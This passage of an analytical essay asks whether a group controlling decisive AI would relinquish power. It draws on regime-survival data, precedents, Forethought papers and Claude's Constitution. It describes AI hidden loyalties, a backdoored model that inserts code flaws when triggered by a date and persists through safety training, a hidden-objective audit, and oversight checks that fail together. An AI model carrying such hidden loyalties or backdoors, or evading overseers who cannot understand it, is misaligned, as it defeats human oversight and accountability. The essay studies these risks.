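Data from Geddes and colleagues show how much these choices matter even for ordinary dictatorships. Military leaders lose office at a rate of 16% to 20% a year, depending on the source. At those rates, between 11% and 17% would last ten years, compared with 25% of military regimes. The median autocratic regime of any kind survives for 14 years, but the median unbroken period of autocracy in a country lasts 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy.

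In Bolivia, for example, men who were or had been army officers ruled from 1964 to 1979, and a dataset based only on the leader's background would record one military regime. Geddes and colleagues record three: a general's alliance with civilian groups, a short period of rule by senior officers, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer, a former colonel. When each of the first two fell, another undemocratic group took over, and Bolivians gained no more say in who governed them. More than half of the autocratic regimes that have fallen since the Second World War were also replaced by undemocratic rulers.

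For a custodian, we should therefore ask separately how long its leaders stay, how long the organisation keeps control, and how long anyone has the power to stop all AI projects. The junta rate is relevant to the leaders and perhaps the organisation. The nuclear rate is a better guide to how long the power would last, because states have replaced the people in charge of nuclear weapons many times and kept the weapons.

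### Do a few features predict better than the labels?

Groups with the same label often behave differently. Those differences give some evidence about three features that might matter more than the label: early armed opposition, a safe exit for the people holding power, and an outsider who can make them hand it over.

Early armed opposition separates the revolutionary regimes fairly well by how long they lasted. Of the three that moderated early (Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau), only Algeria's lasted thirty years. Of the 17 that stayed radical, 12 (71%) did. Four of the five that failed lost a war within their first few years, and the fifth was Nicaragua. So 12 of the 13 radical regimes that survived their early conflicts lasted thirty years. There are only three moderates to compare them with, and if Nicaragua counts as a fourth, as it does in the book's chapter on accommodation, the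 rates become 25% for the moderates and 75% for the rest. Either way, revolutionary groups have very different prospects, and a forecaster who knows only that a group is revolutionary can't tell which prospects it has.

It is less clear that a safe exit makes holders of power leave sooner. Geddes and colleagues find that 60% of autocratic leaders escaped death, prison and exile after a transition to democracy, compared with 27% after a transition to another autocracy. The chance of escaping after democratisation was 80% for leaders of ruling parties, 63% for military leaders and 36% for personalist dictators. Yet ruling-party regimes last longer than military ones, and force ended more of them. If safety alone decided when leaders left, party leaders would be the quickest to go and the least likely to need forcing out.

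A safe exit may still affect how rulers leave once they can no longer stay. Personalist dictators, who have the most to fear, seldom negotiate, and force ends more than 80% of their regimes. How rulers leave also matters for what follows, since nearly three-quarters of the breakdowns without force led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of the forced ones. Promising a lab's staff immunity and future employment might therefore prevent the lab's control from ending violently, without making it end much sooner.

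Outside enforcement has the best record of the three. Nuclear weapons allow an unusually clean comparison, because some of their holders answered to a superior and others didn't. The American army gave up the bomb in 1947 when Congress told it to, and the civilian commission that took over later lost custody and was abolished. Of the ten states that built nuclear weapons and had no superior, nine still have them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had weapons but not the launch codes, all gave the weapons up.

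The other precedents show the same pattern. The Second Bank of the United States, the Federal Reserve in 2020 and the UN administration in East Timor all faced someone who could end their powers and wanted to, and all three gave them up. Counting the American army and the atomic commission, that makes five out of five. Of the six holders with no such enforcer, three stayed beyond their deadlines (the Bolsheviks, Assimi Goïta in Mali and South Africa in Namibia) and three left (José Figueres in Costa Rica, Amadou Toumani Touré in Mali and Italy in Somaliland). These eleven cases are not a random sample, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that enforcement usually works and that, without it, whether holders leave depends on their own restraint.

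Supervision without force seems to achieve much less, since UN trust territories became independent at nearly the same time as neighbouring colonies. The enforcer must also want the handover. For example, the governments that supervise the High Representative in Bosnia could close the office but have repeatedly decided not to.

We should judge beforehand whether an outsider can remove somebody, using things that people can observe, such as who commands the troops, pays the staff and has the codes. Otherwise a critic could object that enforcement explains too much, because we often don't know that an outsider can remove somebody until it happens. Judged beforehand, enforcement would have predicted the outcomes for the army in 1947 and South Africa in 1966. It would have been less help with Touré, who had soldiers and chose to leave.

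The labels are still somewhat informative, mostly because they indicate how likely these features are. Central banks nearly always have a legislature above them, and revolutionary parties nearly always fight a war. But if a forecaster can find out directly whether anyone could remove a particular custodian, that is a better guide than the label.

### Conclusions that hold for every precedent

No precedent with a usable rate makes it safe to assume that a custodian would be gone within ten years. Even military regimes, which fall fastest, have about a one in four chance of lasting that long. The record also gives little support to a condition that the holder judges for itself. The biologists after Asilomar are the main exception, but they were relaxing restrictions on their own work.

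The comparison between the two custodians is also fairly robust. The lab is more likely than the coalition to end up beyond outsiders' reach under every change in the sensitivity table except equal weighting, which makes their probabilities equal by design. Under the other changes, the gap ranges from 6 to 25 points.

The probabilities themselves are not robust. Changing one choice at a time moves the lab's estimate between 41% and 75%, and combining changes widens the range. For example, the estimate falls to 23% if we drop nuclear states and also count trusteeships from their UN agreements. Two popular generalisations also fail. South Africa gave up its bombs, Costa Rica abolished its army and Touré stepped down, so it is not true that nobody gives up decisive power willingly. France's Corps des mines and the growth of central banks after 2008 count against the belief that experts with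 a technical task stay within it.

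## Could decisive AI break the historical patterns?

Every ruler in the historical record has depended on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce something to tax. Much of what looks like restraint in past rulers came from knowing that these people might refuse. If AI did their work, a custodian could stay in power without them, so earlier rulers might be a poor guide to how long it would do so.

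### When rulers stop needing people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives Ghana as an example of this dependence in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He recalls that soldiers took power there but handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent had spread through so much of society. In 1977, Ghanaian doctors and lawyers went on strike against military rule, and the army could not run the hospitals and courts without them. Rulers with sufficiently capable AI could use it to do the strikers' work.

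Dependence on people also limits who can take power. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to overthrow a government. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and soldiers are loyal to the state. Governments also buy from several manufacturers, so these companies would have to conspire with each other. A company that made autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if one AI developer were far ahead of the rest, it would not need the other companies either.

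Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risks from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design:

- A loyal workforce. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it. They could have AI staff trained to obey one person, and could then replace even the allies who helped them into power.
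- Hidden loyalties. An AI system might appear to serve the law while really serving one person. If AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and inspectors who knew less than the developers might never find it.
- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the strongest AI, which would give them better plans, weapons and propaganda than anyone who opposed them.

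A safety-motivated group that controls decisive AI would have exclusive access to it from the start, since that exclusivity is most of what makes the AI decisive. The group could later gain a loyal workforce as it replaced its engineers with AI, and a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would then have little effect.

Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make AI in armies and governments follow the law. But they worry that a leader will demand obedience in the rush of a crisis, before anyone has settled what the AI should do if the leader's orders are illegal. Replacing people would also take time. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but robots would have to improve a great deal before they could do everything people do. Until then, a custodian would still need people in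 power stations and chip factories, and those people could refuse to work.

### Why AI could make rule last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could pursue nearly any goal for millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to do this.

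The institution would need a record of its goals that does not decay. Laws and scriptures have gaps, and once their authors die, nobody can ask them about a new problem. The institution could store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it whenever something unexpected came up. Keeping several copies and following the majority would reduce errors. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting an item wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

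The institution would also need workers who keep pursuing those goals. AI workers' values might change as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset the workers or have a fresh copy of the original AI review important decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this step than of the storage. This step also assumes that somebody has learned how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If nobody has, AI systems would probably end up in charge, and the people who thought they controlled them would lose power too.

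*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have ended or changed past governments, each of which AI might weaken.

| Source of instability | Past example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A dominant custodian would have no equal abroad |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI does not age, and better medicine might keep leaders alive |
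| New technology and ideas | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group could control or halt new technology |
| Rebellion from within | Armies turned against their rulers | Loyal AI could replace the army and watch everyone else |

The second row matters more when rulers can't be overthrown. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, has estimated that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small because so many dictators lose power in other ways first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 10% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying. Such rulers last a little over eight years on average. Eliminating death would raise the average to ten years and eliminating overthrow would raise it to fifty, while eliminating both would let them rule indefinitely.

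Short-lived juntas could therefore be a misleading precedent. Their high failure rate is for rulers whose helpers can turn on them or stop helping. If AI removed this weakness, a custodian could have a better chance of lasting thirty years than any of the precedents had.

The million-year claim is much stronger than this point requires. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution could have no more than about a one in 1.4 million chance of failing each year. Even revolutionary regimes fail at about 1.1% a year. A custodian would be thoroughly entrenched long before it approached the lower rate. It also wouldn't have to plan for permanence. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a dominant group could make itself safe for a few decades and decide later whether to extend that. The governments that supervise Bosnia have similarly kept their office open by repeatedly postponing its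 closure.

### Would secure power make rulers kinder?

Most people who imagine a ruler whom nobody can remove expect the worst. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in August 2026 that secure power would improve most rulers. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, and describes this as an uncertain guess. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
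2. Past rulers did most of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted other people's land or labour, or received bad information.
3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost, and could always ask for the truth.
4. People's values change with their circumstances, so decades of safety and honest advice would make a fairly decent ruler better.

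Herd thinks one secure ruler may be less dangerous than millions of people with AI that can invent new weapons. He does not recommend this, though, and would prefer that nobody build decisive AI until we are better prepared.

The second premise has some historical support. Herd mentions a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output fell badly in later years. Officials who exaggerated their harvests also contributed a lot to China's famine after 1958. But Mao did hear the truth from his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who wrote to him in July 1959 about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng for it and pressed on.

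Herd's critic cousin_it thinks rulers would want a flattering AI and would get one. Herd replies that a very capable AI would not flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would know it. That knowledge would be some deterrent, though Mao knowingly dismissed Peng for criticizing his policies.

Cousin_it's main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well but was horribly cruel to the people of the Congo, where nobody could hold him to account. Herd attributes the cruelty to greed for rubber, which an AI-rich ruler would not need. The comparison can't show whether power or greed was responsible, because Leopold had both more power and more to gain in the Congo than in Belgium. Cousin_it's better point is that being useless to a ruler can be as dangerous as being useful. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and drove them off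 their land. Herd answers that the United States wanted the land. A ruler with abundant resources might leave everyone enough to live well, but the ruler alone would decide whether to do so.

### Who takes power, and what it does to them

Even if most people are fairly kind, those who seize power may not be. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that people willing to take over are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of potential rulers are cruel, and that half of them would seize power if they could, compared with 5% of the others. About 17% of those who seized power would then be cruel, more than eight times the share among potential rulers.

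Herd's range already allows for powerful people being somewhat worse than average, and Davidson concedes to Herd that cruel people often behave badly because it gets them something, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better. The two disagree mostly about how strongly worse people are selected for power, which depends on how the custodian got its power. A legislature that appoints a committee can reject people who seem too eager, while nobody screens a person who seizes control.

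Several of the best-known psychology results on whether power changes people have not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards soon mistreated students playing prisoners, but recordings later showed that the organisers had coached the guards to be tough. A 2006 paper reported that people who felt powerful were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Ten years later, a project repeated one of its experiments with students at about twenty sites and found no such effect. A 2010 claim that holding an expansive posture raises testosterone and risk-taking failed in a larger study in 2015, and one of the original researchers no longer believes it.

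Two other findings bear more directly on Herd's argument. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead reported in 2010 that leaders who craved dominance withheld information from their own groups and sidelined talented members, but only when they could lose their position. Herd would predict this. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders in a game complete control over how much money they and their followers received. Leaders with more followers and more options took more for themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. These leaders behaved worse even though their positions were secure, but unlike Herd's ruler, they gained money by doing so.

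Neither study provides much evidence about someone who rules for decades. Together they suggest that security removes one motive for abuse but leaves others, which is a weaker conclusion than Herd's claim that security makes people better.

His argument also gives little reason to expect a handover. It concerns how a ruler would treat people, and Herd assumes the ruler stays as long as he or she likes. He even expects that someone with secure power would be unlikely to commit to a fixed future path, because doing so would give up freedom. If he is right, a custodian that has not made a binding commitment to hand over power before it becomes secure probably never will.

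### Does a sincere motive help?

A safety-focused group might reply that it doesn't want power for its own sake. In 2008, years before he made the case for pivotal acts, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why such a belief could be honest but unreliable. People who gained power in ancestral tribes could use it to have more children. But people are not perfect liars, and a man who openly wanted power for himself would have won few followers. Evolution might therefore have favoured people who sincerely believed that the leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. These people could not have warned anyone that, once in charge, they would enjoy power and believe they deserved to keep it, because they had not planned to.

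Yudkowsky acknowledged that this might be a just-so story, and that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly equal, which leaves less room for chiefs. The part about sincerity has better evidence. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side, even when they could earn more money by being accurate. A lab's leaders spend years arguing to investors, recruits and governments that their lab should be in front, and this probably affects them in the same way.

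Some revolutionaries may have had dangerous ideals before they gained power, rather than being corrupted by it. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that Stalin might have approved of sending opponents to camps long before he had the power to do it. Another reader suggested that an ideology promising an enormous benefit in the distant future is especially good at justifying a grab for power now. Preventing human extinction is about as large a benefit as anyone could promise, and the argument is harder to resist because the benefit may be real.

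Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be beaten, and gave George Washington as his example. In March 1783 Washington talked some of his unpaid officers out of defying Congress, and that December he resigned his command. His conviction was partly about procedure, since he believed that a general should answer to Congress even when Congress was failing his men. Lenin was just as sincere, but his conviction was about the result, and he dissolved an elected assembly that threatened it. Concern for AI safety is also a conviction about a result, and by itself it gives a custodian no reason to hand power to people it considers careless. A record of obeying decisions it thought were wrong would be better evidence that the custodian would give up power.

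Institutions have also led rulers to give up power. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Later dictators generally left on time for more than two centuries, but they commanded citizens who expected them to leave. Once generals had soldiers personally loyal to them, Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would recreate the conditions under which the Roman time limit failed.

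### Could an AI hold its owners to a promise?

The same technology might instead bind the group that controls it. *AGI and Lock-in* says that an institution could preserve a rule that future decisions must be made democratically. It also suggests that groups who distrust one another could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise. A custodian could similarly train its AI to stop working for it on a certain date unless an outside body voted to continue. As with an independent central bank, people who wanted to break the promise would no longer control whether it was kept.

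*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI models to have, contains an early version of part of this idea. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons, much as Davidson does, that seizing power used to require many people's help and that a model that refuses could replace the check those people provided. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, describes the constitution as the most sophisticated document of its kind and its treatment of conscientious refusal as the most striking part.

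But a rule against illegitimate power does not commit a custodian to leaving. A custodian could gain its power lawfully, then overstay by repeatedly postponing its end date, each time for a respectable reason. The AI would have to recognise when lawful authority became illegitimate, which courts and voters often dispute. A fixed end date would be much easier to apply.

Control over the rule is a larger problem. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic does not say who may change the document or who must approve a change. Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make amendment difficult, since the text is at best a second draft. That is reasonable for now, but a custodian that could rewrite its AI's values whenever it liked would not be bound by them. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist legitimate correction and retraining.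 This protects people if the model's values are wrong, but it also leaves the company's own restraint as the main obstacle to training away a refusal.

An AI that nobody could retrain would close this loophole but make any mistake permanent. One compromise would require outside approval for changes to the few rules that limit the custodian, and let the custodian correct everything else freely. The outsiders would need a technical means of blocking changes, such as holding part of the code that authorises training, as well as a legal right to do so.

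The rule would also have to apply to every model that matters. Anthropic's website introduction to *Claude's Constitution* says that the document covers the company's general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A custodian's most powerful model might well be for internal use only. The introduction also says that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

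Outsiders would need a way to check all this. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. So auditing can work, but an auditor with only the access the custodian chooses to give may miss what matters most. It would also be hard to prove that no unrestricted copy existed elsewhere.

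In another 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. It is worrying that hidden loyalties might survive in the same way, but mildly encouraging that a rule set to take effect on a certain date might too. Unlike with a hidden loyalty, however, a custodian would know its own rule was there and could design training to remove it.

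Several critics object to relying on a model's character at all. An essay in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the company that builds and sells the model. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a training tool that creates no legal liability. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, argues that nobody, including a "safety conscious" lab, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It accepts that guardrails are useful but holds that a model's personality cannot replace democratic decisions. These objections are right about models that answer only to their makers, but are weaker against a model that several mutually suspicious parties had designed and could inspect.

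### When the checks fail together

Outside supervision usually relies on several checks, so that one can fail without disaster. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these checks would fail together if the supervisors could not understand whoever they were supervising. Rost's example is a superintelligent AI with a narrow mandate in government. Humans can override it, and it is sincerely trying to do its job.

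Central banks show how separate checks work in ordinary conditions. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, its leaders still have to answer questions in the legislature, and politicians can still replace them when their terms end. Each check can make up for weakness in another because legislators and their economists know enough to judge the bank's performance. Without that knowledge, they could not follow the bank's explanations, tell whether its leaders' answers were true, or know when to replace them.

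Suppose a custodian faces three checks, each of which misses a serious abuse 20% of the time (an invented figure). If the checks fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same experts, who are fooled 20% of the time, all three will miss it 20% of the time. The stored copies in *AGI and Lock-in* have the same weakness, since a single event could corrupt them all. The custodian could protect against this by spreading its copies around the world, but its overseers would find it much harder to acquire several independent ways of understanding its AI.

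Rost also gives three reasons why an exceptionally capable authority's remit would tend to grow. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. In a crisis it would act beyond its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because it had helped. Since problems overlap, it could always find a connection between its own task and the next one. Central banks have expanded in all three ways, despite being much less capable.

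One objection is that Rost's result is built into the tests. They come from democratic theory, which requires that people be able to understand and challenge those who govern them, so a governor that nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That answers the objection only partly, since people can understand all of those institutions fairly well. But the practical worry doesn't depend on democratic theory, because a check that requires someone to judge the custodian's work will fail if nobody can judge it.

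Rost's case also differs from a custodian's because people would still be in charge of the custodian, and outsiders can understand people's motives. But outsiders might fully understand the custodian's leaders without understanding their AI. The leaders could then explain every decision with evidence that only their AI could assess, and they might believe their own explanations.

The most direct remedy is to give the overseers their own AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. This would help only if the overseers' AI came from someone other than the custodian, because otherwise both AIs could have the same hidden loyalty. Giving the overseers AI also conflicts with the custodian's purpose, which was to stop anyone else from building equally strong AI. A coalition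 could manage this conflict better than a single lab, because its members could share the powerful AI and check one another's copies.

Some checks require little understanding. A member state that supplies a data centre's electricity can cut the power without following the AI's reasoning. Members can let a mandate expire by not renewing it, without proving that the custodian has done anything wrong. Such checks would be less likely to fail when the overseers were confused, but they would work only while the custodian depended on that state's electricity.

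All of these arrangements are much easier to make early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve very rapidly. Until then, nobody knows who will end up with decisive AI, so even the most powerful leaders have a selfish reason to limit whoever does, but the eventual winner would no longer have that reason once it won.
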